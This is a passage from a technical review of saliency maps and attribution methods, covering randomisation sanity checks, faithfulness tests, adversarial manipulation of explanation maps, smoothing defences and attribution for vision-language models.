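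Beylier and colleagues add up the attribution on each object, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, and average it over a fixed set of game images instead of interpreting single maps. Because the images stay the same throughout training, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. They also test the agents' behaviour, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. To justify this caution, they cite a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of the claims they based on such maps. Beylier and colleagues report that their method revealed differences between learning algorithms, as well as agents that relied too much on redundant senses, and that these patterns matched measurable differences in behaviour.

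Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are harder to explain because they produce a long series of outputs instead of one class score. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of map on a model with about three billion weights. In the deletion test, the researchers removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. In the insertion test, they added those pixels to a blank image. They scaled the results using the blank image and the full image as reference points.

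| Map, tested on photographs with captions | Deletion of 30% (lower is better) | Insertion of 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.34 | 28.02 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for this type of model | 52.92 | 45.67 |
| Gong and colleagues' own map | 50.34 | 45.22 |

Grad-CAM was clearly worse than AttnLRP on both tests, so a method that suits ConvNets may work less well on other architectures. Gong and colleagues' own map adds up the direct contributions of each part of the image to the score of the next word, without using gradients. Because it ignores indirect contributions, it takes little enough computation to use during training. They say it may be less faithful than gradient-based maps in general, although it did about as well as AttnLRP on these tests.

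They then reward the model during training when more of its map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the relevant part of the image. This makes the maps look more sensible but, as with the polar bears in the snow, a map that highlights the right place doesn't prove that the model relied on what is there.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the parts of a training image that most influenced a prediction on a test image. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for each image, then take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on one image also tends to lower it on the other. Differentiating the cosine with respect to the training image's pixels gives a saliency map of that image, which they smooth with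 SmoothGrad.

The result depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image was of a person, and the dog when the test image was of a dog. Bacha and George also checked the method by masking parts of training images and retraining the network, which is closer to a causal test than inspecting the maps. However, the cosine describes only a small change to the finished network, and an image's influence over the whole of training may be different.

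In language models, researchers use the same first-order estimate for activations inside the network. The direct way to measure what an activation does is to replace its value a with the value a′ from another text and run the model again. Doing this separately for millions of activations takes millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates the change in the output F as

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the activations at once.

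The estimate also has the same weakness as gradient times input. If the output depends on an activation as in the levelled-off function, replacing 2 with 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimate is 0. Replacing 0 with 2 changes the output by 1, but the estimate is 2. Researchers can catch overestimates by making the highest-ranked replacements and measuring how the output changes. Activations whose estimates are wrongly near zero are harder to find, because they don't rank high enough to be tested this way.

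Attribution graphs extend the idea from single activations to chains of them. Each node is a feature inside the model, and each link shows how much one feature contributes directly to another. Some versions replace parts of the model with a simpler substitute and hold other parts fixed, which makes the links linear and the first-order calculation exact. It remains uncertain whether the substitute works the same way as the original model.

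## 2016 to 2026: tests of whether saliency maps reflect the model

Until 2016, researchers mostly judged saliency maps by whether they looked clear and fell on the object. A newer kind of test changes something a map should depend on, such as the chosen class or the network's weights, and checks whether the map changes too. Some of the sharpest maps hardly changed in these tests.

### Different units, nearly the same picture

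*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compared the deconvnet, the plain gradient and a rule that, like guided backpropagation, combines their conditions at the ReLU. All three methods use the user's choice of which unit to explain and the pooling switches recorded during the forward pass on the photograph. The gradient and the combined rule also use a record of which ReLUs were active.

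The two researchers ran a photograph through the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, kept the records fixed and changed only the unit being visualised. They tried the most active unit in a layer, another unit picked at random, and a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially in the deepest layer, where the units are the class scores. The gradient and the combined rule picked out a foreground object, but choosing another class did not make them pick out a different object.

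The two-pixel example shows how a rule can lose the difference between classes. Suppose the network has a second class with the score T = h1 − 3h2. At (3, 1), S is 3 and T is −1, and their gradients are (2, −3) and (1, −4). Guided backpropagation gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), which differ only in brightness because it blocks the signal through h2 for both classes.

This makes the deconvnet pictures of 2013 weaker evidence of what a feature map responds to. Zeiler and Fergus had projected each feature map using the photographs that activated it most, so the photographs were already typical of what it responds to. A dog's face in the projection may come from that choice of photograph and not from the feature map. Activation maximisation doesn't have this problem, because it starts from noise.

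Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried eight versions of the backward pass and found that the edges of objects appeared only in those that removed negative signals. The edges remained recognisable even when unpooling ignored the switches and put each value in the centre of its region. Crisp outlines therefore depend heavily on removing negative signals, which raises the question of how much they depend on what the network has learned.

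### How a random network can return the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly recover the input image. Their analysis starts with a small ConvNet whose weights are random. The core of the argument needs only one layer of filters, a ReLU and a layer of class weights. Let p be a patch of the photograph, w_k the k-th filter and v_k the weight that connects it to the class score. The three rules then send back to the patch

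gradient: Σ_k v_k · 1(w_k·p > 0) · w_k

guided backpropagation: Σ_k max(v_k, 0) · 1(w_k·p > 0) · w_k

deconvnet without pooling: Σ_k max(v_k, 0) · w_k

The argument has four steps:

1. The condition w_k·p > 0 selects the filters that resemble the patch more than its negative. If the filters are random, the average of the selected ones points in the direction of p.
2. In the gradient, the class weights v_k are as often negative as positive, so the selected filters tend to cancel and leave noise.
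3. Guided backpropagation drops the negative class weights. The selected filters now add up, and their sum resembles the patch.
4. The deconvnet also drops the negative class weights, but it adds filters whether or not they resemble the patch, so they cancel again. Max-pooling changes this because each switch marks the position where a filter matched best.

A patch of two pixels with values (2, −1), relative to the average, shows the effect. The filters are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each occurs twice, once with a class weight of 1 and once with −1. Only (1, 0) and (0, −1) are active. The gradient adds and subtracts each of them, which gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation gives (1, −1), which has the same light and dark pixels as the patch. The deconvnet adds all four filters, which gives (0, 0).

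Guided backpropagation adds up filters that resemble each patch of the photograph. Because each filter covers only a small patch, a moderate number of filters can rebuild that patch, and the rebuilt patches together form a picture of the whole photograph. A different class would have different random weights, but the filters added up would still resemble the patches, so the picture would stay much the same.

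Nie and colleagues extended the analysis to more realistic networks and supported it with experiments. They left open how guided maps in trained networks filter out parts of the image layer by layer. The theory explains why a guided map from an untrained network can look like the photograph, but it doesn't rule out that training affects which parts remain.

### Replacing the weights or the labels

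*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map reflects the model. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it can't help find faults in the model, because those faults are in the weights.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) replaced the network's trained weights with random ones in two ways. Cascading randomisation started with the output layer and worked down, randomising more of the network at each stage, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. The other method randomised one layer at a time and left the rest of the network as trained. The paper repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

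To compare maps before and after, they used four measures:

- The rank correlation of the pixel values, with their signs, is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The rank correlation of the absolute values ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness.
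- The last measure compares the directions of edges in different parts of the two maps.

As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero.

Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when they randomised a network's weights, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however much of the network was random. They also tested a network that estimates a child's age in months from a skeletal X-ray. Its guided map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network, so a doctor could not learn from either map how the trained network had arrived at its estimate.

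Grad-CAM's result depends partly on the similarity measure. For Inception v3, its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two guided methods. A Grad-CAM map is a few soft blobs, so two maps can have similar local patterns even if the blobs have moved.

The second test shuffles the training labels so that they no longer have any relation to the images. Large networks can still memorise which label goes with which image. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to get more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right, although the networks did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

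Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided maps also changed, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive values to most of the digit. Someone who saw only those maps could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing about what a zero looks like.

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness, without using a model or training data. Its output for three photographs looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it, as measured by SSIM. Edges often coincide with the features that a person expects to matter, so viewers may mistake a map that only traces edges for an explanation of the model.

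Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one random 3-by-3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the responses. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the value changes and the edge shows up in the map.

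### Why gradient times input looks unchanged

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. When most of Inception's weights were random, the maps from both methods still showed the outline of a bird, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The photograph causes this, because both methods multiply by it or by its difference from a baseline. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, note that multiplying an image by two different random vectors gives two pictures that look much alike. For a row of four pixels with the values (9, 8, 1, 0), the random gradients (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1) give the products (9, −8, 1, 0) and (−9, 8, 1, 0). Their absolute values are identical, so a map of absolute values is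 the same for both. The signed products have a rank correlation of −0.8. Over thousands of pixels, random signs agree about half the time, and the signed correlation approaches zero.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication, which reduces integrated gradients to the average gradient along the path. After randomisation, these maps looked like noise, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual version. The signed rank correlation fell to near zero for both versions. So integrated gradients does respond to the weights, but a viewer can't see this in the usual version because the photograph is still visible in the map.

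In a model that judges whether a film review is positive, the maps with and without multiplication by the input both changed when the weights changed. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the map sums the attributions over that list to give one value per word. The input contains no picture that could remain visible in the map, and the positive and negative products partly cancel in the sum. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which takes little effort and shows how much of the visible structure comes from the input.

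Gupta and Arora changed the map so that it passes the tests. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the classes at each pixel. A pixel with a positive value for the chosen class stays in the map only if no other class gives it a higher value, and a pixel with a negative value stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network with k classes, no class is favoured, so a pixel survives with probability 1/k, and with 1000 classes the map is almost blank. For VGG-19, a deep ImageNet classifier, the map went almost blank whenever they randomised any one layer, while the maps for the trained network looked about as good as before the change.

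A blank map is a useful warning to the viewer because it does not look like an explanation. However, the calculation guarantees a sparse map for a random network, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the remaining pixels are the ones the trained network relies on.

### Signals that forget where they started

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the photograph, so it must fail for another reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that many backward rules that depart from the true derivative lose the information from the later layers on the way back to the input.

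Their explanation is clearest for LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes on only positive contributions. Each layer multiplies the signal travelling back from the output by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose this matrix is (2, 1; 1, 2) in every layer, and two classes send back the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2), after two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and after three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are almost proportional. After enough layers, the map looks the same whatever the class and whatever the weights near the output.

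Negative numbers can prevent this. With the table (1, −1; 1, 1), the two signals stay at right angles through any number of layers. The true gradient keeps the negative weights, so it can keep the classes apart. Guided backpropagation also keeps the negative weights, but it blocks negative signals at every ReLU, so the result about non-negative tables doesn't apply to it exactly.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

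Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a map could look the same for a trained network and a random one without the saliency method being at fault. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so a map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show one centred object. The task can confound the comparison because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures researchers use to test the maps.

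They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one task, half of the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to identify which ones. This network's guided map of an ordinary digit differed clearly from a random network's. In another task, some pictures contained both a digit and a rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to identify.

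In the most realistic task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps for a network with about 77% accuracy highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. Maps for a random network, and for one trained on ImageNet but not on this task, highlighted both. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in all the tests, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in them to prefer the plain gradient.

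These experiments refute the broad claim that guided maps don't depend on the model. They also fit the theory that a random network returns the whole image, provided that training teaches a network to filter out the parts it doesn't need. But they don't show that guided maps are reliable in ordinary use. The printed examples come from tasks built to make the difference large, while in the X-ray example, which used the task the network was actually trained for, the guided map looked the same with random weights.

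Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, also objected that cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers still work as trained in its early stages. A strongly activated channel in those layers is likely to contribute strongly to the output even though the weights above it are random. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting what that channel responds to, rather than change as much as possible.

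They also observed that uninformative maps can score very well. A method that produced new random noise each time would pass, because its maps before and after randomisation would not be similar. Ranking methods by how much their maps change therefore favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient.

The tests still show that if a map looks the same for a trained and a random network, its appearance can't be evidence of what the network learned in training. Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them does.

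### The plain gradient under other tests

If a map marks the pixels that carry the information, a classifier should do worse without them. But its accuracy may also fall because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. To address this, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the images and trained a new network on what was left, a procedure known as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). According to the summary in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several attribution methods performed close to random rankings.

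Retraining makes ROAR's results harder to interpret, because the accuracy belongs to a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its head alone, and the map correctly marks the head. If the experimenter removes the head from the images, a new network trained on them can learn to use the tail, and the accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the image doesn't, which can differ from whether the original network used them.

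Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the gradient on pictures in which the location of the useful features was known. Each picture had two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with an uninformative pattern, and either block could hold the digit. For normally trained networks, the gradient highlighted both blocks. They called this feature leakage, meaning that the map marks where useful features appear in other pictures as well as where they appear in this one. Similarly, the saliency map for Birchfield's network marked the empty corner in which a white square would have changed the score.

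A network that must find a digit in either of two blocks needs weights at both, so it is sensitive to changes in both. The gradient correctly measures this sensitivity, but the assumption that a large gradient marks a discriminative feature fails. That assumption held much better for adversarially trained networks.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. A complete method divides up the score among the input features. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For sufficiently rich classes of models, methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to changes in a feature.

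With a single pixel, the reason is easy to see. Take the baseline 0, the input x = 2 and these three functions:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

g(x) = x/2

h(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1), for x of 0 or more

All three rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 2, so any complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 1. But brightening the pixel slightly leaves f unchanged, raises g and lowers h. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its values of 0, 0.5 and −1 distinguish the three cases, but only for very small changes. The theorem rules out a guarantee across all such models, though attributions may still be informative about a particular one. Making the change and running the model again would show the effect directly.

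### When the test of faithfulness is itself unreliable

Most recent studies remove pixels without retraining the model, as in the deletion test, because this takes less computation. Poolpol and colleagues examined how much the result depends on what replaces the removed parts. They tested maps from a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion, using 116 scans.

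The table gives the area under the curve of the network's confidence as more patches disappear, for two of their methods and a random ranking. A lower value means the confidence fell faster, which should indicate a more faithful map.

| Ranking of the patches | Black patches | White patches | Darkest value in the scan | Patches hidden from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
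| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the random ranking does almost as well as the best methods. The black is far darker than anything in the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapses because the picture looks abnormal, regardless of which patches are missing. A transformer processes an image as separate patches, so researchers can make it ignore some patches instead of blacking them out. When Poolpol and colleagues did this, both methods did far better than the random ranking.

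The study stresses that the order of the methods also changes with the replacement. The two best methods differ very little and their confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between a good and a random ranking is the more convincing result. The classifier was right for only 57% of the scans, and the study didn't include the plain gradient. Still, anyone who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was very useful.

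The choice of class also matters. Some maps for transformers show the network's attention without referring to any class. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, for a fairer comparison, raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, so much of its advantage came from information about the class.

### Pointing at the object and fidelity to the network

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) shows that how well a saliency map locates an object can differ widely from how faithfully it reflects the model. The study applied many methods to 752 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. It used a pointing score to measure whether the maps found the object and a fidelity score to measure faithfulness. Higher is better for both.

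| Map | Pointing, VGG16 | Fidelity, VGG16 | Pointing, ResNet50 | Fidelity, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.793 | 0.093 | 0.654 | 0.063 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.892 | 0.022 | 0.871 | 0.022 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.869 | −0.017 | 0.759 | −0.016 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.855 | 0.098 | 0.543 | 0.012 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.175 | 0.946 | 0.128 |
| Kim and colleagues' method, 28 by 28 | 0.948 | 0.206 | 0.952 | 0.142 |
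| The same, 224 by 224 | 0.925 | 0.069 | 0.953 | 0.082 |

On both networks, guided backpropagation's maps fall on the object more reliably than the plain gradient's, but their fidelity is lower. One would expect this of maps that partly reproduce the photograph, since the object usually has the strongest edges. Anyone who chose between the two methods by checking whether their maps fell on the object would therefore choose the less faithful one.

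The plain gradient's fidelity is also low, but a difference in resolution complicates the comparison with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps have only 7 by 7 positions here, while the gradient's have 224 by 224. The fidelity of Kim and colleagues' own method falls from 0.206 to 0.069 on VGG16 when they produce its maps at full resolution, so the score appears to be biased towards coarse maps. Comparing the gradient with guided backpropagation is safer because their maps have the same resolution.

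An LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions loses information from the later layers. Its fidelity is still slightly higher than the plain gradient's on VGG16, but much lower on ResNet50. Failing a randomisation test therefore doesn't reliably predict a poor fidelity score, which fits the doubts about these tests.

### Adversarial training and the opinions of viewers

Instead of changing the map, one can change the network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied how adversarial training affects gradient maps. For a simple model H(w·x), with a smooth function H, they show that the gradient at two nearby images x and x′ can differ by at most

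max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply the function bends, so a function that bends less sharply gives more stable maps. A ReLU bends abruptly, and no such limit holds at the bend. In the two-pixel example, where S = 2h1 − h2 + 3h3, the gradient jumps from (2, −3) to (−3, 2) when the second pixel becomes brighter than the first, because h1 switches off and h3 switches on.

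Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels in all three image collections tested, and the maps changed less when noise was added to the photograph. But they changed more relative to changes in the class scores, so two pictures with almost the same scores could have noticeably different maps. Blurring the feature maps slightly after the first block of layers reduced this problem, but plain gradient maps were still less stable by this measure than with ordinary training in all three collections.

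They then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced them. The table shows the average ratings alongside two results for CIFAR-10, one of the two collections the pictures came from. The faithfulness score measures how much the prediction changes when the highest-ranked pixels are removed and the holes are filled to blend in with the picture.

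| Training | "Sufficient information" | "I trust the classification" | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% | 0.23 |
| Adversarial, with blur | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% | 0.24 |

In a direct comparison, 58% of the students found the third network's maps the easiest to understand, and only 15% chose those from ordinary training. The students described the maps from ordinary training as too noisy. The faithfulness score improved only a little on CIFAR-10, and on the other collection, pictures of clothing, it was practically the same for all three networks. So faithfulness can't be the main reason for the large difference in ratings. The students also placed more trust in the classifications of the two networks that were wrong about twice as often.

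## 2017 to 2026: changing the saliency map without changing the prediction

Randomisation tests change a network's predictions and check whether its saliency maps change too. From 2017, researchers also tried the reverse, checking whether the map stayed the same when the prediction did. They changed how the pixels were encoded, altered the photograph very slightly, or added a term to the class scores that the softmax cancels, and found that the map often changed.

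### A constant added to every input

A program can store the same photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this freedom to build two networks that compute the same function. If every input x becomes x + m, where m is a fixed image, each weighted sum in the first layer rises by w·m. Lowering the bias b by the same amount cancels the rise:

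w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the scores and their derivatives stay the same. The 2013 saliency map therefore passes this test, but gradient times input fails it because it multiplies by the stored pixel values. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at (3, 1) is (2, −3) and the contributions are (6, −3). After a shift of (1, 1), the stored image is (4, 2) and the contributions are (8, −6). The contributions now add up to 2 instead of 3, and the biases supply the remaining 1.

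Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with two networks that were both 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the first network's map leaves out the background and the second's leaves out the strokes. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, which changes with the encoding.

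That baseline fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. When the shift was a faint drawing of a cat, the cat was visible in saliency maps for a digit, both with gradient times input and with integrated gradients from either baseline.

The cat is a contrived example, but subtracting the average training photograph, as the Oxford group did, is the same kind of shift. Two teams could use equivalent networks and publish different contribution maps because they prepared their photographs differently. Each map would be correct relative to its own baseline, so the problem is that the baselines are unstated, not that the network is unstable.

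### Small changes to the photograph

The plain gradient is more vulnerable to changes in the photograph itself. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for nearly invisible changes that disturb a map but, unlike adversarial examples, keep the predicted label the same. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a small ConvNet, using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

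Even when every pixel value moved up or down at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the 1000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average, for all three methods. The overall shape of the maps changed little, however, so this measure overstates how different they would look to a viewer.

Deliberately chosen changes of the same size altered the saliency map far more and hardly affected the network's confidence. In one example, the network still correctly labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

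The explanation uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes from one image to the next. For a small change δ to the image x,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H·δ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives of the score. In a linear classifier H is zero, so no change to the photograph can alter the map. In a network with many inputs, thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the gradient, much as they add up to a large change in the score for an adversarial example. Maps for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures were indeed harder to disturb.

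Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit, S = g(w·x), but that example explains only part of the result. The unit's gradient always points along w, so changing the image makes every pixel of the map brighter or fainter by the same factor. The highlighted region can move only if different units come to dominate the gradient. In larger networks, the direction that most disturbs the map can also be at right angles to the one that most changes the score.

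The researchers stress that the gradient method works correctly. Each map gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity differs between two images that look alike. But a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis may get a different answer for a scan that looks identical.

### Maps chosen in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and asked whether a photograph could produce a map that they had chosen beforehand. The altered photograph had to meet three conditions:

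1. The network's output stays approximately the same, including the probabilities of the other classes.
2. The map closely resembles the chosen target.
3. The change to the photograph is too small to notice.

They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs for each. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, a backward pass with weights adjusted to patterns in the data. In each run, the target was the map of another randomly chosen photograph.

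All six methods produced maps that closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs remained very similar to the originals. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the map of a cat. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Results were similar for the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and the method also worked on CIFAR-10.

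Guided backpropagation was as easy to manipulate as the other methods. Invisible changes to the photograph could alter its maps greatly, even though the maps had hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones.

### Why the gradient can turn so quickly

All images with the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, just as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so its direction changes only as fast as the surface bends.

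For an image with two pixels, the surface of constant score is a curve. If that curve is a circle of radius 10, moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees. If the radius is 0.1, the same movement turns the gradient by about 57 degrees.

A ReLU network is more extreme, because its surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. In the two-pixel example, the images (3.15, 3.1) and (3.1, 3.15) both have a score of exactly −3. Their gradients are (2, −3) and (−3, 2), so the saliency map changes from (2, 3) to (3, 2), although each pixel changes by only 0.05.

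To derive a limit on such changes, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

The slope of this function rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. A high β makes the rise steep, so the function is almost a ReLU, and a low β spreads it over a wider range. Let n be the gradient scaled to length one. For two images p and q on the same surface, they prove that

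‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient doesn't become arbitrarily small there. The distance d can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical photographs may be far apart along a folded surface.

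Halving β halves the limit. For a ReLU, β is in effect infinite, so the theorem gives no limit. This is consistent with the experiments but doesn't prove that every photograph's saliency map can be manipulated without changing the prediction. The theorem covers only the gradient, and the evidence for LRP and the other propagation methods is experimental.

### Smoothing as a defence

The theorem suggests a simple defence, which is to keep the classifier's ReLUs for the prediction but replace them with low-β softplus when computing the map. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well. For all six methods, lowering β recovered the original map from a manipulated photograph.

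In the two-pixel example with β = 1, the gradients at the two images with a score of −3 are about (−0.44, −0.52) and (−0.56, −0.40). Each entry changes by about 0.12 instead of 5. Smoothing therefore makes the map far more stable, but the order of the pixels still switches.

SmoothGrad works for a related reason. For a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over copies of the image with added noise from a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. More noise corresponds to a lower β. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but the two methods produced visually similar maps there. Softplus smoothing takes only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50 of each.

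A defence may fail once an attacker knows about it, so the researchers also attacked the smoothed maps directly. In 100 targeted attacks, the smoothed gradient and LRP maps mostly ended up less like the target than the unsmoothed maps did, even though the attacks changed the photographs at least as much. Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad gave similar protection, weakening the attacks without stopping them altogether.

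As with SmoothGrad, the smoothed map belongs to a different function from the one that made the prediction. As β fell, the gradient maps grew more like those of LRP and guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the randomisation tests. The experiments measure stability but don't establish that the smoothed maps are equally faithful to the original network.

### Defences in training and a comparison from 2026

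One way to avoid this mismatch is to train a network whose own surfaces are less curved. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines three ways to reduce this curvature. Weight decay keeps the weights small, softplus replaces the ReLUs during training as well, and a penalty on the Hessian directly reduces the second derivatives. Maps from networks trained with a stronger Hessian penalty changed less under random perturbations.

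*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) points out that computing the exact Hessian for every training image takes a great deal of time, and instead proposes training that protects the ranking of the pixels. A penalty on the training images also can't guarantee low curvature for other inputs. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore limits the curvature and slope of each layer, which limits the curvature of the whole network. In its experiments, gradients were more stable and training accuracy did not fall.

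Kim and colleagues propose changing how the map is computed instead of changing the network. Their method, sharing ratio decomposition, divides the activity at each position of a layer among the positions in the layer below that produced it. They compared it with the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a version of LRP under targeted manipulation, using VGG-16 and 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs. The manipulation could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Their method's maps stayed closest to the originals, both in local structure and in the correlation of pixel values.

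The result is encouraging, but the comparison has three weaknesses. The attack used the same step size for every method, while Dombrowski and colleagues had chosen one for each, so part of the difference may reflect how well the attack suited each method. Kim and colleagues also gave every position in the last convolutional layer the same weight, which removes the part of their method that depends on the class and leaves an attacker less to change. Finally, they left out softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad, so the comparison can't show whether their method is better than the defences from 2019.

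### A term shared by all the class scores

Altering a photograph changes the input, so one can still argue that a new map for a new image is legitimate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem that occurs even when the image stays the same. Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to the score of every class:

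S′_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)

The softmax cancels the shared term, so all the probabilities remain exactly the same for every image. Each saliency map, however, now shows the gradient

∇S′_c = ∇S_c + ∇g

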